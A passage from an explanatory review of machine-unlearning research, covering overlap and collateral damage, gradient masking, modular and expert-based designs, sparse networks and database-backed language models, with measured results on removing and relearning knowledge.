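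To test whether the unlearning lasted, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whose data the models had memorized. They then questioned each model 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people and counted the people whose data it revealed at least once. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked least, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a lot.

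The pattern did not hold for all the data. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, even though its localization score was still close to chance. After MemFlex was applied, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. The test therefore could not always recover data when a method had changed the wrong weights.

The test was also fairly mild because it trained only small add-ons to the last two layers, which were outside the masks. This could restore the model's tendency to answer but could not directly repair the weights that had held the data. Training all the weights might recover more. The researchers also did not query a model that had never learned about the forgotten people. Such a model might guess some email addresses from the names alone.

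OracleGrad also uses a different loss from SimNPO, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from knowing where the data is stored. A better comparison would apply OracleGrad's loss to a different random 15% of the weights and repeat the recovery test. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues similarly compared right and wrong weights and found no difference, but they looked only at the model's outputs. *LACUNA* suggests that a difference may appear in how easily the data returns.

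Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary dense models may not store memories in such confined places, and that finding those places may be unrealistic. For sensitive data, they think it may be better to confine what the model memorizes from the start.

### Overlap and collateral damage

*LACUNA* controls which weights hold the personal data, but not how much that data has in common with other knowledge. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied this in image classifiers by choosing forget sets that overlapped with the retain set to different degrees. They measured overlap in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final layer. Their entanglement score is

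(V_R + V_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)

where V_R and V_F are the spreads of the retain and forget sets around their own averages, μ_R and μ_F, and μ is the average of all the images. For example, let each embedding be a single number. If the retain set is 0 and 2 and the forget set is 4 and 6, each spread is 1 and the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the forget set to 2 and 4 raises the score to 2.

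Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high overlap scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the average scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612, so even the "low" sets overlapped heavily with the rest. They compared each unlearned model with a retrained one, and every method they tried did worse when overlap was high than when it was low.

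Methods that train on wrong labels did very badly when overlap was high. Suppose the network represents a cat photograph in the forget set almost the same way as another in the retain set. Training it to label the first photograph a truck will probably make it label the second a truck too.

Besides the effect of overlap, most methods were worse at unlearning images that the network had memorized, meaning images it would probably have misclassified if they had not been in the training data. If a network retrained without an image would still recognize it, there is little to unlearn.

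Overlap also predicts which retained knowledge is damaged most, as Dolgova and Stich found in image classifiers. Two papers report the same pattern in language models. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), answers to retained questions deteriorated more when the model's representations of those questions were closer to the forget set. *GONE* (2026) divided retained facts into quarters by their similarity to the forgotten ones. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer differed by 10% between the most and least similar quarters.

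Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that robustly removing a concept from an image generator must damage related concepts. They estimated the overlap between concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4 as κ, the fraction of a concept's activations that lie close to those of its neighbours. κ was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs.

They tested 13 methods on castles and four kinds of animal. Some methods kept a model from drawing a horse when the prompt asked for one, but not when the prompt described a jockey at a racetrack. Others prevented both but also damaged the model's pictures of donkeys. Averaged over the five concepts, no method removed the named concept from more than 90% of pictures while keeping the score for related concepts above 80% of the original. TRUST came closest, removing the named concept from 94.2% of pictures and keeping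 the score for related concepts at 76.4% of the original.

STEREO, which removed the concepts most thoroughly, did more damage the higher κ was:

| Concept removed | κ | Score on related concepts (% of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

The relationship was much weaker for other methods. Wang and colleagues added five more concepts and averaged the results of four methods, including STEREO. As κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the score on related concepts fell only from 65.0 to 58.8.

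They also prove a lower bound on the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that the removed concept still appears for any prompt, γ is the upper limit on the average shift in activations on prompts for other concepts, and L describes how strongly such shifts affect the pictures. If removal were equally thorough and L were the same, the minimum damage for dogs would be about 3.3 times that for castles (0.89/0.27). After STEREO, Wang and colleagues measured shifts of 257.0 for the neighbours of dogs and 75.9 for those of castles, which fits this ratio well.

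The proof is less convincing than the measurements. It assumes that thorough removal must shift every activation in the target's region by some minimum amount. If a prompt for a donkey produces an activation in the horse region, the assumption already implies that the donkey's activation must move, which is close to the theorem's conclusion. The model can also still generate a donkey correctly from a shifted activation.

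Wang and colleagues also have to derive the share of other prompts that fall in the overlap from the share of the target's region that overlaps, and these shares can be very different. For example, if a model knows 100 concepts besides horses, and only donkeys overlap with horses, then removing horses affects at most 1% of the prompts for other concepts, however large κ is. The proof needs an extra regularity assumption to rule out such cases. The results are good evidence that thorough removal often damages closely related concepts, but they don't establish how much damage is unavoidable.

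### Changing the model and keeping the data

Forget sets and concepts differ in more than their overlap, so dogs may be harder to remove than castles for other reasons. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same and changing the model.

They trained six language models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. In each layer they designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons as biology weights. The training then treated articles in three ways:

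- Biology articles changed only the biology weights.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, the biology weights were zero during the forward calculation, so the model had to learn to do without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

The six models received this treatment for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps, with ordinary training before that. Shilov and colleagues delete the designated weights after training to remove a capability, but Wybitul and colleagues left them in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

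Three measures of overlap, including a version of Zhao and colleagues' score, confirmed that more masking separated biology further from other subjects. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking. The training treated medicine, chemistry and environmental science as non-biology, but they also moved away from unrelated topics, by a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on these subjects contain some biology, which the masking also affected. Cloud and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they confined training on the word "California" to a single number in the activations. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, even though the masking did not target them.

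Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove biology from all six models with three methods. One was RMU. Another was weighted gradient ascent, a version of gradient ascent with ordinary training that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, so that the best-learned material goes first. The third was weight divergence regularization, which Siddiqui and colleagues designed to move the weights far from their original values, θ₀. It minimizes

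L(retain) − λ · √(average of (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²)

The researchers compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which typically means that a model gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The table shows how much less damage was done to the most separated models than to the model trained without masking.

| Method | Unrelated topics | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
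|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times less, but the errors overlap | Slightly less, but the errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |

The weak result for weight divergence makes sense, because its loss never uses the biology articles. The loss rewards any movement of the weights that leaves the retain set intact, so separating biology from other subjects helps it less. The RMU result involves very little damage, about a hundredth of that for weight divergence. The ranking of the models under RMU also didn't follow their degree of separation perfectly, since the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

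This is the best evidence so far that sharing causes collateral damage rather than merely accompanying it. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change other properties of a model too. For example, masking concentrates biology in a small set of weights as well as separating it from other subjects, and either change might reduce the damage an unlearning method does. Wybitul and colleagues also trained only one model at each level of masking. Repeating the training several times would be useful, because Michaud and colleagues found that random initialization can determine whether two skills are separable.

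Neither this experiment nor *LACUNA* shows that ordinary training stores knowledge separately. With weighted gradient ascent, the model trained without masking was damaged most at every level of forgetting. This result supports Lee's view of ordinary networks, but it also shows that the same architecture, trained on the same text, can forget with less damage if masking is used during training.

Wybitul and colleagues did not test how quickly the models relearned biology, so their result concerns damage but not persistence. Tang and Khanna (2026) provide some evidence about both in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. They separate the knowledge after training by adding a loss term that pulls together the model's representations of different versions of a forget example and pushes them away from its representations of the retain set.

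In one experiment, they trained a model on *TOFU* with this term and the retain set for five rounds, without the usual forget loss, and then ran ordinary unlearning for ten. They compared the result with 15 rounds of ordinary unlearning. Separating the representations first raised a combined score for forgetting and retention from 0.734 to 0.771 with SimNPO, and from 0.654 to 0.704 with NPO. But the separation step had already halved a measure of how easily the model could recite the answers, so some of the benefit may come from extra suppression rather than easier unlearning.

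They also retrained the unlearned models on 40 examples from the forget set. A model unlearned with SimNPO alone recovered 53% of its lost performance within 32 steps. Adding the separation term to the unlearning loss slowed recovery for SimNPO and for gradient ascent with ordinary training, but did not prevent it. The term made no useful difference for NPO, where the model barely relearned with or without it. Separate representations may reduce how much knowledge persists after unlearning, but these results are far from showing that the knowledge is gone.

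### How training text ties facts together

Some of the sharing comes from how the training text presents facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught language models the same facts about fictitious people in different forms. They trained some models on a separate text for each fact, and others on paragraphs that combined many facts about a person. They then tried to remove some facts and keep the rest, using gradient ascent or the task vector method.

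They varied the strength of unlearning and scored the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention. A score of 0.5 means the model loses wanted and unwanted facts at the same rate. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own text. When the training paragraphs mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, they were close to 0.5 in nearly every case. The models had learned the same facts, so the difference must come from how they learned them.

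Unlearning worked better when the forget set was everything in a paragraph, such as a person's entire biography. It also worked better when each fact had its own sentence. Wu and colleagues suggest that paragraphs that mix facts lead a model to attach all the facts about a person to the name, so changing one affects the others.

Training on three wordings of each fact to be forgotten made those facts harder to remove, while doing the same for the facts to be kept made unlearning more selective. When all the facts had several wordings, unlearning improved overall. Varied wording strengthens each fact, but it may also help a model organize facts so that they are easier to separate.

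These experiments added facts to models that had already finished pretraining, and facts learned in pretraining may behave differently. If the result holds for those facts too, removing someone's address while keeping their career will be harder than removing everything about them, because real biographies usually mix facts, often within one sentence. A developer could rewrite the training text to separate such facts, but would need to guess which ones people will later ask to remove.

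## Networks trained so that parts can be removed

Lee makes exceptions for networks that confine a subject to chosen weights during training, and for truly sparse, interpretable ones. Researchers have built small versions of both. They have also built models from separately trained parts, and models that look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. Most of these designs require a developer to prepare for removal in advance by changing how the model is trained.

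### Deleting designated weights

Gradient masking becomes a removal method if the developer deletes the designated weights at the end of training. Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. Their forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers, steered what the model learned from the forget stories into those neurons, and then deleted them. A few more training steps on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

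When every forget story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data gave more robust removal than deleting part of the network. Deletion did better than filtering only when some of the forget stories had no label. After a correction for general damage to the model, deletion was no more robust than RMU. It also made the model worse on the other stories, and this damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

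They then tried a model with 700 million weights, masking only 20 words and word fragments related to viruses and cells, such as "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the designated neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. This is encouraging, but two texts are a very small relearning test.

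Shilov and colleagues got better results by masking the weights' gradients in every layer. They trained a model on Wikipedia, using the design that Wybitul and colleagues later reused, and then set its biology weights to zero. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The table shows how much less compute ordinary training would need to reach the same loss, so a higher figure means a worse model. The last column shows how many steps of further training each model needed to match an ordinary model on biology.

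| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filtering out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

A model that had learned biology normally and then unlearned it with RMU needed only 50 steps to relearn it. The filtered models are close to models that never learned biology, so by this test gradient masking removed the knowledge instead of just suppressing it.

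The masked model was slightly worse in general, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were as weak as the masked model on other subjects. The masked model then relearned faster at first than the model without biology articles, but their later progress matched. Some of the masked model's biology knowledge was apparently easier to recover than the rest.

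The filtered models did better on culture, geography and history because the saved compute went to more text about those subjects. Masking also made the complete model poor at biology even before deletion. Ordinary training would have reached the same level with 85% less compute. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to keep a full version for trusted users, such as medical researchers. Looser masks reduced the figure for the complete model to 30%, and the model was still fairly weak at biology after deletion, with a figure of 88%.

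### Absorption

If a developer has labels for all the unwanted text, filtering it out is simpler than masking. The main argument for masking is that labels are never complete, and that what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject tends to be stored in the designated weights too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that the labelled text first creates useful features in the designated weights, and that these features then help the model predict the unlabelled text, leaving less error for the other weights to correct.

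The network with the output (a + b)x shows how this could work. Masked training on a labelled example left the general weight a at 0.3 and raised the designated weight b to 0.7, which made the output correct. If the next example is on the same subject but has no label, both weights are free to change, but neither does because there is no error left to correct. Deleting b still returns the output to 0.3. Filtering would have removed the labelled example, and training on the unlabelled one would then have raised a to 1.

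The order of the examples matters. If the unlabelled example comes first, it raises both weights equally, to 0.65 and 0.35, and deleting b leaves most of the knowledge in place. Absorption also requires the designated weights to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, which runs each text through only one of several experts. Absorption did not occur, and deleting the expert for the forget stories removed nothing unless all of those stories were labelled.

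Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a 64-million-weight model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target for removal. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights, whereas a filter would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, but all of these models are tiny.

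Gradients from the finished model partly support the explanation. Unlabeled Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the designated weights than English text did. But Spanish text updated the other weights almost as strongly as English text did, so gradient size can't fully explain the low leakage.

The removable part can also absorb too much. Masking harmed the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science far more than filtering out biology did (38% compared with 7%). Some of the lost knowledge is probably biology that a filter would have missed, and some may be knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

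### A module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient masking to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

output = E₀(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where h is the layer's input, E₀ is the main part of the layer, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A text about virology switches on the virology module and always trains it, but trains the rest of the network only half the time. Ordinary text always trains the main part, and sometimes runs with a random module on so that the network learns to tolerate it.

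In the main test, a model with 800 million weights learned from 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects from one training run, whereas filtering requires a new run for each combination. For the five combinations that Roland and colleagues compared, filtering took five times as much compute and gave similar results. GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

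Relearning was about as hard as in the filtered models, but the test used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1% of what the model had originally seen. Shilov and colleagues trained on up to 92 million tokens.

A simpler design did nearly as well. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the four subjects, froze it, and trained a small low-rank add-on for each subject. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on at once and when only half of the text had labels. In the half-labelled test, GRAM with its modules removed predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the add-ons.

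Much of the 60% probably reflects grammar and general vocabulary, which any model learns from other text, rather than knowledge of the removed subject. But the average loss doesn't show whether the model still has a few dangerous details, and Roland and colleagues didn't test the models on questions about hazardous knowledge. They also don't know how the later training that turns a language model into an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

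### Experts trained on separate data

Many large language models use a mixture of experts. In each layer, several feed-forward networks, the experts, sit side by side, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, and the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

where gᵢ is a weight based on the score. In ordinary training, all the experts learn together from all the data, so there is no reason for one of them to contain a whole subject and nothing else.

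In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained the experts separately. They started from a model with seven billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each owner of a private dataset copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy as a new expert alongside the frozen original. The owner also trains the row of router weights that controls when the model uses the new expert. Joining the experts and rows produces the final model, with no further training on the private data.

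An owner's data affects only that owner's expert and router row, so deleting both achieves retrain equivalence without retraining, leaving exactly the model that would exist if the owner had never contributed. An optional step weakens this guarantee slightly by tuning the router on public documents that owners chose for their similarity to their own data. A deleted owner's choices could therefore leave a small trace in the remaining rows.

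The design works like sharded training, but each part can rely on a shared public model, which avoids much of the accuracy loss that sharding causes. With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. The design needs extra resources mainly when the model runs. The full version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion weights for each token, compared with seven billion for the public model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its other abilities hardly changed.

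The guarantee covers only the owner's data, so a fact that also appears in the public text will remain. Shi and colleagues also gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether the models could continue the text almost word for word. The full model reproduced 0.7% of the documents, and the public model, which was not trained on them, reproduced 0.1%.

Weights that the experts share need similar care. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, a 2026 paper, combines finished models by keeping their feed-forward layers as separate experts and averaging their other weights. Deleting an expert leaves the contribution of the model it came from in the averaged weights. The developer can subtract that contribution if someone has kept the model's original weights.

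### Moving knowledge into new experts

These methods all require a decision before the model learns the subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to avoid this by moving hazardous knowledge around inside finished models. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router picks much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and add a copy of each.
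2. Train the model further. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones. Extra loss terms push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

REX was tested on three models with roughly 26 to 35 billion weights. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for more than half of the MMLU drop in all three models, which fits the other evidence that the unintended damage is mostly to related knowledge.

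It's less clear how much of the knowledge REX moved. On Intern-S2, another of the models, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on the biology questions only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%, so most of the drop came from a method that usually just suppresses knowledge. The new experts did hold some knowledge, though, since putting them back into the cleaned model raised accuracy to 61.9%.

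Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives ordinary further training. After 250 million tokens, the Qwen model's accuracy on the biology questions had risen only to 42.8%, whereas that of a model unlearned with RMU alone had risen from 44.1% to 78.3%. Unlike in a usual relearning test, however, they put the hazardous experts back before the training and deleted them again afterwards, so that those experts could absorb whatever the model relearned. A developer can do that, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts and would train the remaining weights directly. Even with this procedure, Intern-S2's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

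### Networks with mostly zero weights

Sparse networks, in which each neuron connects to only a few others, can be trained without choosing in advance which subject to remove. Researchers may then be able to identify the connections that perform a task and delete them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

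They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, such as neurons, and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

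Gao and colleagues understood some circuits well enough to predict the model's mistakes. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over all the brackets and other tokens so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly.

The researchers deleted the nodes in a circuit to check that they had found the right ones, and this severely harmed the task. A removal test would also have to measure the damage to other tasks, which could be considerable because the nodes have many connections outside the circuit. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only nine belong to the circuit. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and the circuit uses four. Deleting only the circuit's own connections might do less damage to other tasks than deleting whole nodes.

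A removal test would also have to measure how easily the network relearns what was removed, and nobody seems to have published such a test for these networks. Sparsity might not do much to prevent relearning, because an attacker could train all the weights, including those that had been kept at zero.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

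Later work has made some progress on interpreting individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in a dense model. But one weight can take part in many circuits, so knowing what it does on one kind of text may not be enough to delete it safely. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies larger models, trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. They have about 416 million weights, of which at most 90% are zero, so at least about 42 million are non-zero.

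Training a dense network and then deleting most of its weights would take less compute, but this did not produce simpler circuits in the image classifiers tested in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026). A likely reason is that the dense network had already learned how to do the computation, and deleting weights removed connections without reorganizing it.

### Facts in a database

The most direct way to make facts deletable is to keep them out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes how to train a limited-memory language model, which looks facts up in a database while it writes. The developer first marks the facts in the training text and copies them into a database. During training, the loss leaves out the words that the database supplies, so the model is not trained to memorize them and learns to write the database query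 instead.

Forgetting then means deleting rows. On *TOFU*, this made the model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never had the forgotten facts, with no loss of general ability and no use of the retain set. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a successor that searches its memory with lists of numbers instead of written queries, gave similar results. It did much worse on factual questions when the researchers switched off its memory, which suggests that the facts had moved out of the weights.

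SimNPO also does well on *TOFU*, so a stricter test is useful. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested the weights and the database separately by deleting facts and then questioning the same model with its database on and off. The model almost never gave a deleted answer with the database off, but it still answered between 0.7% and 13.6% of the questions correctly with the database on, depending on how the researchers had built the database.

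These failures come from the rows that remain. For example, someone might delete the row for Marie Curie's birthplace but leave another under her maiden name, Skłodowska. The remedy is to search the database more carefully, which is much easier than searching billions of weights. But a deleted fact may also follow from facts that nobody deleted, as with Ron and Ginny's relationship.

Some newer models have a memory table made of trained weights. It holds a list of numbers for each of many short word sequences, and the network uses the list whenever that sequence appears in the text. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes facts by changing these lists. This is easier than changing facts in a dense network because the table shows where to look. However, changing one list can affect many facts. The network uses the list for "New York" in every sentence that names the city, so the method penalizes changes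 more heavily when a sequence is short or common. Deleting an entry also may not remove the fact, because the rest of the network may also have learned it.

### Advance decisions, skills and scale

The designs differ most in what a developer has to know before training begins.

| Design | Decided before training | Skills as well as facts? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | Subjects, with labels for some of the text | Yes, for example a language | 700 million weights |
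| GRAM | Subjects, with labels for some of the text | Yes, for example Lisp | 5 billion |
| FlexOlmo | Which data trains which expert | Yes, for example mathematics | 37 billion |
| REX | Nothing about the subject, but the model must have experts | Tested on biology and cybersecurity | 35 billion |
| Sparse weights | Only the degree of sparsity | Simple skills, but removal is untested | 416 million |
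| External database | Which kinds of fact to store outside | Facts only | About 1 billion |

A database can handle deletion requests that nobody predicted, because the developer only has to decide in advance which kinds of facts to store there, such as birthplaces and addresses. A skill such as multiplication has no row to delete, so a database can't help with the capabilities that worry Lee most.

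Modules can also hold skills. In a small example without text, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to move around a grid with two kinds of goal, only one of which they wanted it to reach. The network had one expert for each kind, and they masked gradients when they could see which kind it had reached. Using only the expert for the wanted kind worked fairly well even when they had this information in just 1% of cases. With 5%, it did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels.

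The skills in a language model may be harder to tell apart than the two goals in that test. Cloud and colleagues say that gradient masking may improve the trade-off between removing one capability and keeping another that depends on it, but doesn't eliminate that trade-off. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible by any method when the two capabilities overlap substantially. For example, much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also needed to make a biological weapon, and a developer still has to decide which module it belongs in.
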